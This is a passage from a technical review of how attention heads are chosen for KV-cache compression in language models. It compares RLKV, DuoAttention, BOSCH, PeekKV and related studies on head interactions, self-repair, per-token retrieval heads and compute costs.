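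Part of the loss at 60% comes from the short cache rather than the choice of heads. Streaming heads had 128 sink tokens and 256 recent ones during training, but only 16 and 64 in most of the tests. In a separate run on the mathematical problems, Llama scored 80.8 with a full cache and 75.0 with RLKV at 60%. Doubling the short cache to 32 sink tokens and 128 recent ones raised the score to 80.4. Some of the streaming heads evidently needed text from slightly further back, but not the whole context. When a loss appears at this point, enlarging the window is a better first step than giving more heads a full cache.

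Du and colleagues also restricted the heads that each method ranked highest, to test which method had found the more important heads. On two of the three models, restricting RLKV's top heads reduced accuracy much faster than restricting DuoAttention's top heads or random heads. On the third, Qwen3-4B, restricting either method's top heads reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

Restricting the two methods' top heads also caused different errors. On problems that the model had solved with a full cache, restricting DuoAttention's top heads mostly led to fluent solutions that ran out of space before reaching an answer. Restricting RLKV's top heads mostly led to wrong answers or loops of repeated words. Du and colleagues infer that RLKV's heads keep the reasoning consistent from step to step. There were exceptions for Qwen3-4B on two benchmarks when 80% of the heads were restricted.

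Reasoning models tended to reach the length limit both when Du and colleagues restricted DuoAttention's top heads and when they used the method as intended, keeping a full cache for those heads and restricting the others. These failures therefore don't establish that DuoAttention's heads help a model to finish while RLKV's heads help it to reason. The categories also overlap, since a model stuck in a loop will reach the length limit if nothing stops it.

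RLKV differs from DuoAttention in both its data and its training signal, and Du and colleagues didn't compare it with PruLong. RLKV's advantage over DuoAttention could come from rewarding correct answers or from using mathematical reasoning instead of passkeys. Training PruLong with next-token loss on the same 3,000 solutions would help separate these explanations. If the resulting heads were as good as RLKV's, a team could avoid generating new solutions at every training step.

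## Choosing heads as a set

Halving the cache of Llama-3-8B means restricting 128 KV groups at once, but most scores measure one head while all the others work normally. The damage from restricting many heads can be much larger or smaller than the sum of their individual scores.

### Why single-head scores don't add up

Suppose heads A and B fetch the same fact, and the model needs only one copy to answer. In another model, head C adds 1 to the answer's logit and head D subtracts 1. The table scores each head by how much the output changes when a researcher removes that head.

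| Heads removed | Output, redundant pair (A and B) | Size of change | Output, opposing pair (C and D) | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| A or C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B or D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who trusts the single-head scores would restrict A and B and lose the fact, while using memory on C and D, which could be restricted together without any effect. Keeping the sign of each change solves the problem for C and D, whose changes of −1 and +1 add up to 0, but not for A and B.

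If *E* is the measured effect of a removal, the interaction between two heads is what the single-head effects leave unexplained:

$$I_{AB} = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

This is 1 for the redundant pair and −2 for the opposing pair. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the joint effect of any set of heads equals the sum of the single-head effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. Ten heads have 1,013 such terms, 45 of them for pairs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten heads in GPT-2 small and found that some heads with weak individual effects had substantial effects in combination.

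Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the effect of replacing heads together can be far from the sum of their separate effects. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and replaced heads' outputs with outputs from sentences about other people. Replacing the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit's outputs replaced, the other 118 heads were on balance shifting the model's output towards the wrong name.

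Opposing heads also appear in long-context retrieval. *SEAL* (2025) removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B, a model with a 32,000-token context, and tested how accurately the model found numbers in a long text. Removing some heads lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while removing others raised it by as much.

Some apparent interactions come from the choice of measure. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removed pairs of heads and measured the KL divergence. One pair had a joint effect of 0.032, while its single effects summed to 0.018. Another had a joint effect of 0.004 against a sum of 0.019, so removing both heads did less damage than removing one of them alone. The paper calls these heads mutually substitutable backups, but removing two backups should do more damage than their single effects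 suggest, as with A and B. This result looks more like the two heads oppose each other.

KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Even when two heads' effects on the logits add up exactly, the ratio of their joint effect on KL divergence to the sum of their single effects can therefore range from about 0, for equal and opposite changes, to about 2, for equal changes in the same direction. The sycophancy study reports ratios from 0.16 to 1.74 for its pairs, which don't prove that the heads interact. A logit difference would be a better test.

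### Self-repair

Redundancy is easy to overlook because a head may contribute little until another head is removed. When researchers remove a component, later components change their outputs and make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later components compensate for a removed attention layer. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with how much that logit fell. When they removed a middle layer, later components restored about 70% of the loss. Often, one later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally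 lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, so removing the head raised the right token's logit. Multiplying single-head scores by a constant therefore can't correct them for self-repair.

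Some of the repair needs no other head. The model's final rescaling divides the residual stream by a number *S*, proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so *S* falls to a smaller number *S′* and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component reacts, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

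If the logit is 10 and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02, removing a head that contributed 0.5 changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. How often removing a head shortens the stream also depends on what replaces its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, setting its output to zero shortened the stream every time, while substituting its output from another text did so 91% of the time.

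### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Three heads, known as name movers, copy the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead in logits fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single-head effects.

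Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail completely here. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, gradient and single-head effect, so nothing measured on either head distinguishes them. Their remedy is to measure each candidate *u* twice, before and after removing a set *S* of important heads:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

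A head scores zero if it is useless or matters equally in both cases. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, as the score's average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.12 across 12 tests of four mechanisms.

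A head can compensate for a removed head without being a backup for it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair generally works this way.

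Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later head always subtracts 40% of what the earlier head added. Together they add 0.6. Removing the earlier head lowers the logit by 0.6 instead of 1, which looks like repair, although the later head has followed the same rule throughout. Removing only the later head raises the logit by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The single-head effects sum to −0.2, while the joint effect is −0.6, so the two can differ even when the heads interact through a fixed, linear rule.

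Ahmad and colleagues weakened the earlier signal gradually, instead of deleting it, to tell the two explanations apart. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. They tested neurons and other components smaller than a head in four models, using true and false statements. Of 81 components, 68 changed steadily with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the values at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

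This is good evidence that many components respond in proportion, but the researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common counterweights are. The dispute matters less to an engineer than to someone explaining the model, because either way a score from the intact model may not reflect what a head will contribute once distant tokens are removed from other heads.

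The remaining heads vary widely in how much they can make up for the ones removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads with the clearest induction attention from each of several models. The models lost between 3.6% (GPT-2 large) and 63.7% of their ability to benefit from repeated text. When *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) masked the heads that Llama-3.1-8B was using for retrieval, other heads began retrieving, but accuracy on the needle test still fell from 100% to zero once 20 heads were masked.

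### Searching for a set

There are far too many possible sets of heads to test each one directly. Qwen3-8B has 288 KV groups, eight in each of its 36 layers, and there are about 2 × 10^85 ways to restrict half of them.

Greedy search builds a set one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses it to find up to 12 heads, but first shortlists heads by their estimated and measured individual effects, which could discard A and B before the search begins. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) builds sets of up to eight heads for ranking search results, then swaps heads in and out to see whether the set improves. It considers only the 64 heads that rank results best by themselves. This shortlist would keep two redundant heads but exclude a head that is useful only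 alongside another.

Heads can also be chosen as a set by training their gates jointly, as DuoAttention does. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) trains a gate for each layer to decide which layers keep full attention.

Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, search for the set directly. They restrict heads to a sliding window of the last 1,024 tokens and test whether the model can still do a task. They published the method in April 2026. The task is a needle test with 64 prompts of 32,000 tokens, and a set's score *S* is the share of prompts on which the model predicts every token of the answer correctly. The search minimises

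$$\text{loss} = -\frac{S - S_{\text{none}}}{1.2\,S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{none}}} + 100\,(r - r_{\text{target}})^2$$

Here $S_{\text{all}}$ is the score when all heads have full attention, $S_{\text{none}}$ is the score when none do, and *r* is the share of restricted heads. Missing the target share by ten percentage points adds 1 to the loss, which is more than any gain in accuracy could offset on Qwen3-8B. The heads in a KV group are either all restricted or all given full attention.

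Standard search software struggles with more than about 50 yes-or-no decisions, so BOSCH divides the problem into three stages:

1. **Layer sensitivity.** Starting with the last layer and working backwards, the method looks for the least harmful way to restrict the target share of each layer's groups. It leaves the later layers restricted as it goes and records how much further accuracy falls with each layer.
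2. **A ratio for each layer.** Layers that caused little extra damage get a high share of restricted heads, and sensitive layers get a low one. The method then adjusts these shares until the total meets the target.
3. **Joint search.** The method discards the choices from the sensitivity stage and starts again from full attention. It takes layers with the same ratio, up to four at a time in Qwen3-8B, and searches for the best combination of their heads. It begins with the layers that tolerate restriction best and keeps each result fixed while it searches the rest.

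The joint search can therefore detect that two heads in the same batch of layers are redundant. If the heads are in different batches, it can protect the later one after restricting the earlier one, but it can't change the earlier choice.

### Does a head's role change?

Ghaddar and colleagues argue that fixed rankings suffer from "entanglement", meaning that a head that seemed to need only nearby tokens may need distant ones after other heads have lost theirs, and vice versa. A backup head for retrieval is a plausible example. If they are right, no single ranking can be best for every memory budget.

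Their main evidence is that the chosen sets are not nested. With a fixed ranking, every head restricted at a target of 25% stays restricted at 50%. In Qwen3-8B, BOSCH instead returned 26% of those heads to full attention at 50%. Unrelated choices would have returned about 50%, so the sets overlap substantially but are far from nested. Between targets of 50% and 75%, BOSCH returned 15% of the restricted heads to full attention, compared with 25% for unrelated choices. Results were similar in the other three models, which have 1.7 to 30 billion parameters.

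The researchers then forced some of these heads back into the larger set. At the 50% target in Qwen3-8B, they swapped about 19 of the 144 restricted groups. Average needle accuracy fell from 90.3 to 79.5, and the LongBench score from 41.8 to 34.3.

Both results are consistent with entanglement, but neither establishes it. Many sets may score equally well on 64 prompts, so two searches could return different sets by chance, and Ghaddar and colleagues don't report how much two searches at the same target differ. The swap also replaces heads the search chose with heads it rejected, which we would expect to hurt performance even if every head's role stayed the same. A better control would swap in other rejected heads. A direct test would measure each head's effect before and after restricting the others, as Gong and colleagues do.

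PruLong's gates provide some independent support, since at 70% restricted they worked best when trained for that share.

### How the chosen sets compare

BOSCH compares its method with six rankings, all computed on needle prompts or repeated random tokens. Five of the rankings use attention, including RazorAttention's echo and induction scores. The comparison uses only RazorAttention's ranking, without its sink tokens, larger window or compensation token.

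The sixth, the Fisher ranking, adapts a method for pruning heads and also uses the loss *L*. For each attention weight it computes

$$\Phi_{t,j} = \left(\alpha_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{t,j}}\right)^2$$

It then ranks heads by the share of their total Φ that comes from tokens inside the window, and restricts those with the highest share. The gradient depends on the token's value vector and on what later layers do with it, so the Fisher ranking reflects both, while attention scores omit them. But dividing by the total removes the size of the effect. A head with a Φ of 100 inside the window and 10 outside counts as more local than a head with 0.01 inside and 0.02 outside, although restricting it would remove 500 times as much effect from distant tokens.

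The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without further training. The needle score is the average over six versions of the test at lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The LongBench score includes a mathematics test, so it isn't comparable with the LongBench averages in other studies.

| How the heads are chosen | Needle, 25% restricted | Needle, 50% | LongBench, 25% | LongBench, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
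| Full attention (none restricted) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| BOSCH | 98.9 | 90.3 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| Fisher ranking | 94.2 | 89.3 | 40.9 | 34.7 |
| RazorAttention's ranking | 94.1 | 82.4 | 41.2 | 29.2 |
| Attention inside the window, measured | 95.8 | 84.4 | 43.0 | 33.0 |
| Attention inside the window, estimated | 95.2 | 75.9 | 40.1 | 30.0 |
| Distance to the most-attended token | 98.0 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 34.7 |
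| Blocks of text needed to cover most attention | 97.8 | 71.6 | 50.5 | 33.7 |
| Whole layers, chosen by search | 93.2 | 89.7 | 47.7 | 36.3 |
| Whole layers at regular intervals | 72.9 | 19.0 | 43.3 | 34.2 |

BOSCH scored highest in every column, and in the other three models at every ratio tested. Its lead over the Fisher ranking on needle tests grew from one point with 50% of the heads restricted to 9.3 points with 75% restricted (72.7 against 63.4), as we would expect if interactions matter more when more heads lose their distant tokens. However, BOSCH has an advantage on the needle tests because it chooses heads by accuracy on the same kind of task.

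On LongBench, which is a fairer comparison, BOSCH led the Fisher ranking by seven points at 50%. More than half of this lead came from code completion, where BOSCH scored 54.0 and the Fisher ranking 25.2. Without code completion, the lead shrinks to about three and a half points.

In these results, using attention sometimes worked as well as using the loss, or better. At 25%, ranking heads by the distance to the most-attended token gave a LongBench score of 51.1, close to BOSCH's and ten points above the Fisher ranking's. At 50%, the two rankings tied. Ranking by distance needs much less computation than a search, so it could be good enough for a team that wants to restrict only a few heads.

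Needle accuracy predicted performance on other tasks poorly. With 25% of heads restricted, BOSCH kept almost all of its needle accuracy, even in the hardest 32,000-token tests with several similar needles, but its LongBench score fell from 57.1 to 52.2. Scores on questions about a single document fell from 45.5 to 37.1, and on questions about several documents from 41.9 to 33.5. At 50%, the score on LongBench's own synthetic tasks, which include finding the passage that matches a summary, fell from 63.0 to 12.6, while the average needle score was still 90.3. Restricting whole layers at regular intervals greatly reduced needle accuracy but gave a higher LongBench score than RazorAttention's ranking.

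The search data is probably part of the reason. Once a set answers nearly all 64 needle prompts, the search has little basis for preferring one that would also preserve question answering. Adding document questions to the prompts would be a simple way to test this.

BOSCH's plain sliding window discards sink tokens, which may also matter, because a head that needs only the first token can then look as if it needs the whole text. DuoAttention used a shorter window but kept the sink tokens, and it restricted half of Llama-3-8B's KV groups with almost no loss on LongBench. The two studies use different models and versions of LongBench, so this comparison is only suggestive.

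Further training restores much of the lost performance. Ghaddar and colleagues restricted 75% of the heads and trained the models on another 2.5 billion tokens. Needle accuracy almost recovered with both BOSCH and the Fisher ranking, and the LongBench gap narrowed. BOSCH stayed ahead, so the initial choice of heads still mattered after this training.

None of the six rankings uses learned gates. This is the most important omission because training gates jointly, like searching for a set, can account for redundant and opposing heads. BOSCH's results show that searching for a set can beat ranking heads one by one, but it is still unknown whether it can beat joint training. Testing both on Qwen3-8B with the same window, sinks and data would help to settle this.

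## Whether the same heads matter throughout a generated answer

DuoAttention, PruLong and BOSCH all choose their heads before the model processes a user's text, and keep that choice for every token of every answer. This works if roughly the same heads always need distant tokens. If which heads need them changes from text to text or word to word, a head with a low average score could still be essential for retrieving a particular fact.

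### The case for one fixed score

Some heads retrieve information regardless of what the text contains. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in Llama-2-7B and 36 in Yi-6B-200K that copied at least one needle token in every test. However, a head could meet this criterion by copying only one token of a ten-token needle each time, which would give it a copy score of just 0.1. The result is therefore evidence that the same heads retrieve across different texts, but not that they do so throughout an answer.

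In May 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, reported that scores were also stable across documents. They insert the same short passage at the start and end of a long web document, then measure how much attention the later copy pays to the earlier one:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L}\sum_{j \in E}\alpha_{t,j}$$

Here *E* and *L* are the positions of the earlier and later copies. In two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one for code and one for reasoning, the scores were so consistent that Zhou and colleagues now use a single document to choose the heads. They show this consistency with a map of the scores but don't report a correlation.

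They let the top 15% of heads read distant tokens and limited the others to four sink tokens and the most recent 8,192. After two short rounds of training, the reasoning model solved 86.67% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition in both 2024 and 2025, the same share as the original model. Its solutions were up to 32,000 tokens long, so one choice of heads was good enough for very long answers. However, the training allowed the model to adapt to that choice, and the window could hold a good part of many solutions.

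Tan and colleagues found similar stability when they scored heads by activation patching instead of attention. In Qwen3-1.7B, a ranking from six samples had a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking from 32 samples. The top 32 heads stayed largely the same when the text length changed, although their order shifted. The kind of needle mattered more. Tests with hidden numbers gave similar lists, but tests with long random identifiers gave less similar ones, so the researchers combined the lists from five kinds of test.

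### Scoring heads at every token

All these scores are averages, which can hide changes within an answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, published in February 2026, scores heads at each generated token instead. The researchers hid a random identifier in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. A head counts as active if it would earn credit under the copy score at that step.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13.0 heads were active at each step, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Of the 1,024 heads, 238 were active at least once during the experiment. The researchers used Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) to compare the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that had the highest average scores. The average similarity was 0.35. The similarity between the sets of heads active at consecutive tokens was only 0.28.

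These figures understate how well a fixed list does. Even if all 13 active heads were on the list of 20, the similarity would be only 0.65. When the researchers lengthened the list to 100 heads, the similarity fell to 0.12, and they concluded that even broad fixed lists miss most of the active heads. Their numbers imply the opposite. If a list of *k* heads includes *x* of the active ones, the two sets together contain at least *k* heads, so

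$$J \le \frac{x}{k}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad x \ge kJ$$

With *k* = 100 and *J* = 0.1236, the list must include an average of at least 12.4 of the 13.0 active heads (95%). The table gives this limit for each of the five models in the study, assuming the reported averages cover the same steps.

| Model | Active heads per step | Share in fixed top 20, at least | In top 50, at least | In top 100, at least |
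|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 54% | 81% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 46% | 75% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 60% | 89% | 99% |

A list of 20 heads is too short, but a list of 100 contains nearly all the heads that copy the needle. Keeping those 100 heads could still take a lot of memory, because in Llama-3.1-8B they could belong to as many as 100 of the 256 KV groups. A head outside the list could also matter if the model needs it to generate a particular token correctly.

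The yes-or-no criterion probably also exaggerates the turnover, because a head stops counting as soon as it attends slightly more to a sink than to the right token.

### Masking the heads that are active now

To test whether the active heads matter, the researchers ran the model twice for each token. They used the first run to identify the active heads and discarded its token. They then masked those heads, ran the model again, and kept the token from the second run. For comparison, they masked either the top heads on the fixed list or random heads, in each case as many as were active on average.

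Masking the active heads did by far the most damage in Llama-3.1-8B, across nearly all text lengths and needle positions. The heads that took over could not make up for the loss, so the researchers concluded that the active heads are irreplaceable.

The way the active heads are chosen largely guarantees that masking them does more damage than masking the fixed list. Suppose 13 heads are active at some step, and seven of the top 13 on the fixed list are among them. Masking the active heads removes every head that points to the right token, while masking the fixed ones leaves six in place. This would happen even if the active heads were drawn at random from a pool that never changes. The result is only partly circular, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the output. It confirms that the heads pointing to the right token help produce it, but not that a fixed list would fail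 to protect them.

The conditions also mask the same number of heads only on average. At a step with 25 active heads, the first condition masks 25 and the others mask about 13. Answers count as correct only if they contain the whole identifier, so a single step like this can determine whether the answer is correct.

A second experiment used the multi-document questions of HotpotQA, with a score that doesn't depend on the token the model is about to produce:

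$$\text{score}(h,t) = \frac{\text{attention on the supporting facts}}{\text{attention on all tokens except sinks and recent ones}}$$

Masking the heads with high scores at each step again did more damage than masking fixed or random heads. This removes the most obvious source of circularity. But the experiment still picks heads that are attending to the evidence at that step, so any fixed list has the same disadvantage.

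The researchers also trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden state. They then hid everything in the HotpotQA passages from the model except the parts that five chosen heads attended to most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score was 0.559 with predicted heads and 0.510 with fixed ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, at 0.539 against 0.499, and in the other three models the predicted heads led by less than 0.02. With ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.388 for predicted heads, 0.377 for fixed heads and 0.381 for random heads that changed at each retrieval. Any practical advantage from choosing heads at each step was therefore small and depended on the setting.

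### Choosing heads once for each input

A compromise is to choose the heads separately for each input and keep them for the whole answer. Go and Park do this in PeekKV, published in October 2026. They first measured how early the important heads can be identified. At each generated token, they recorded each head's largest attention weight on any prompt token, leaving out sinks and the most recent tokens. They then summed these weights over the answer to get a reference ranking of the heads.

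Attention at the last token of the prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with this ranking. At the first generated token, the correlation was 0.77. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the correlation at the first generated token was only 0.41, because answers in code tend to open with formatting. Go and Park therefore skip "format tokens", such as punctuation, articles and programming keywords, and use the first content token. In a line that imports the library numpy, they skip "import" and use "numpy". HumanEval answers opened with about five format tokens, and the correlation at the first content token was 0.77.

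These correlations show that early attention predicts later attention, but not that it predicts which heads affect the output, because the reference ranking is also computed from attention weights. The first token also contributes to the ranking it is supposed to predict. In a five-token answer, it supplies one of the five weights in each head's total.

PeekKV uses the first content token for two decisions. It first divides the cache between KV groups according to attention. A head's score is its largest attention weight on the prompt, and a group's score $S_g$ is the sum over its heads. With *G* groups, an average budget of *b* tokens and a minimum of *r*, each group gets

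$$c_g = r + \frac{S_g}{\sum_i S_i}\,G\,(b-r)$$

up to a maximum close to the length of the prompt. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, *b* was 1,581 and *r* was 8. A group with twice the average score would get 3,154 tokens, and a group with a score of zero would get eight. In practice, the top tenth of the groups received 44% of the budget, and the ranking of the groups changed between inputs.

PeekKV then uses the formula for dropping a single token to choose which tokens each group keeps. It therefore chooses heads by attention and tokens by output deviation.

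The table compares PeekKV with HeadKV, which sets each head's budget from retrieval scores measured in advance, and with a version of HeadKV that uses CriticalKV to choose tokens. In these tests, Go and Park discarded the tokens generated before compression and restarted the answer, so PeekKV did not benefit from having generated part of it with the full cache.

| Model and test | Cache kept | Full cache | PeekKV | HeadKV | HeadKV with CriticalKV |
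|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER | 10% | 93.9 | 89.9 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 1.5% | 50.8 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calling software tools | 20% | 77.7 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 40% | 69.5 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B, RULER | 10% | 85.8 | 75.9 | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| Mistral-7B, LongBench | 1.5% | 43.0 | 39.2 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
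| Mistral-7B, calling software tools | 20% | 63.0 | 54.0 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 40% | 42.1 | 31.1 | 35.4 | 36.6 |

PeekKV did much better on RULER with Llama, but using fixed scores worked nearly as well in several tests and better in two. Its advantage on LongBench disappeared with more memory, and with 5% of the cache, the three methods scored between 50.7 and 50.8 on Llama. Adapting to each input seems to help most when memory is very limited, although the methods also differ in how they choose tokens and divide the budget.

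Go and Park separated some of these factors by replacing PeekKV's signals with attention from the end of the prompt. On RULER, replacing the token scores lowered Llama's accuracy from 89.9 to 89.3, and replacing the head scores as well lowered it to 78.7. On HumanEval, the same two changes lowered accuracy from 72.0 to 66.5 and then to 62.2. So attention during the answer is a better guide to which heads matter than attention at the end of the prompt. To compare per-input scores with fixed ones, they would need to put HeadKV's scores into PeekKV and change nothing else.

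PeekKV's results are also evidence for stability, because PeekKV keeps the same allocation for the rest of the answer. Reading more than one content token helped mainly at very small budgets, and Go and Park attribute that gain to keeping more of the right tokens, not to finding better heads. But their tests don't include long chains of reasoning like those used to train RLKV, in which the model may need different heads at different stages.

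In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue for choosing heads separately for each input. They classify heads by the entropy of their attention, which is near zero when almost all the attention falls on one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's entropy could stay near zero throughout one text and vary widely in another, but they don't report how many heads changed. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a head fixed on a sink from one fixed on a needle, so a change in entropy needn't mean that the head depends more or less on distant tokens.

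### How both findings can be true

A head's average score and role can stay the same while its activity changes from token to token. If 40 heads each had a 30% chance of being active at every token, independently of one another, about 12 would be active at a time. The Jaccard similarity between the sets of active heads at consecutive tokens would be about 0.18, lower than the 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet over 1,000 tokens, nearly every head would be active between 27% and 33% of the time.

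Zhou and colleagues found that their choice of heads was stable, but the amount of text a head needed depended on the query. In a needle test, two tokens received 96.6% of a retrieval head's attention. When the model processed the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, about 8,000 tokens were needed to account for 90% of the attention. They therefore fix the heads but choose the tokens again at every step. The fixed list can't be too short, since reducing it from 15% to 10% of heads lowered a mathematics score from 88.2 to 79.3.

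Saving memory also requires a long list of heads, because if a head needs distant tokens at one step in twenty, the system has to store them for the whole answer. Choosing heads at each step can reduce how much the model reads, but it reduces storage on the graphics processor only if the system moves unused entries elsewhere instead of deleting them.

*Mosaic* (Yao, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the cache in the computer's main memory and predicts during generation which heads need it. The researchers train the predictor on changes in heads' outputs because attention was unreliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of heads had output errors above 20% even when they kept 95% of their attention. This suggests that attention alone can also be a misleading measure of when a head matters.

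To find out whether fixed scores are enough, researchers could measure each KV group's effect at each token. They would first let the full model write an answer. For each token $y_t$ of that answer, they would restrict one group *g* to sinks and recent tokens at that step only, and record the loss in log-probability:

$$E_{g,t} = \log p_{\text{full}}(y_t) - \log p_{g\text{ restricted}}(y_t)$$

They could then choose the same number of groups in three ways: one list for all inputs, one for each input and one for each token. If the fixed list captured nearly as much of the total effect as the per-token lists, changes in activity would matter little in practice. If the per-input lists came close but the fixed list did not, a method like PeekKV would be the right compromise. They would need to test the fixed list on new answers, and the per-token lists would set an upper limit because they are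 chosen with hindsight.

Measuring the effect of one group at a time misses groups that compensate for each other, so the last step would be to restrict all the groups outside each list together and compare task scores. Long reasoning answers would be the best test because they give the heads the most opportunity to change roles.

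## What each method costs to run

Counting runs is a simple way to compare how much compute the methods need. In one run, the model processes one test prompt and its answer. For Llama-3-8B with 600 test prompts, about as many as Wu and colleagues used for each model, recording attention takes 600 runs, because each run gives the weights of every head. Removing the 1,024 heads one at a time takes 600 runs per head, or 614,400 in all. Restricting the 256 KV groups one at a time takes 153,600 runs.

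The times in the table assume that one GPU (graphics processor) needs five seconds for a prompt of 32,768 tokens.

| Measurement | Runs, or equivalent work | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of every head | 600 | 50 minutes |
| Gradient estimate for every head | up to about 1,800 | 2.5 hours |
| DuoAttention's gates | about 8,000 | 11 hours |
| Each KV group restricted in turn | 153,600 | 9 days |
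| Each head removed in turn | 614,400 | 36 days |
| Each pair of KV groups restricted in turn | 19,584,000 | 3 years |

A gradient estimate needs one run and one backward pass per prompt, however many heads the model has. The backward pass takes at most about twice as much compute as the run, so 600 prompts take no more compute than about 1,800 runs.

Each of DuoAttention's 2,000 training steps runs the model once with full attention and once with mixed attention, then does a backward pass. Together, these take about as much compute as running the model four times. Training takes longer than you would expect from this count. Xiao and colleagues report several hours on eight A100 data-centre GPUs.

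### Making ablation cheaper

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to use fewer prompts. Tan and colleagues found that six were nearly enough to rank the heads of one small model. With six prompts, restricting each KV group in turn takes only 1,536 runs. A researcher can also score all the heads by attention or gradients first and remove only the highest-scoring ones, but this may miss an important head that scored low.

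Reusing earlier layers also reduces the computation. Removing a head changes nothing in the layers before it, so the software can save the residual stream from the intact run and restart at the head's own layer. Averaged over all 32 layers, each restart recomputes 16.5 layers, which roughly halves the work. The saved streams take up 8 GiB for a prompt of 32,768 tokens (a GiB is 2^30 bytes).

Compute falls much further if you process the prompt once, keep its KV cache, and remove the head only while the model generates the answer. Each test then processes perhaps ten tokens instead of 32,768. But this measures only the head's effect during generation. In the "archive code 7304" example, the previous-token head acts while the model processes the needle, so removing it afterwards would have no effect.

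### Why full attention maps run out of memory

Attention profiling needs few runs, but it can need a lot of memory. A head's full attention map has one entry for every pair of tokens. With 32,768 tokens and two bytes per entry, the map takes

$$32{,}768^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ GiB per head}, \qquad 32 \times 2 \text{ GiB} = 64 \text{ GiB per layer}$$

The KV cache for the same text takes only 4 GiB for the whole model. Doubling the length of the text doubles the cache but quadruples the map.

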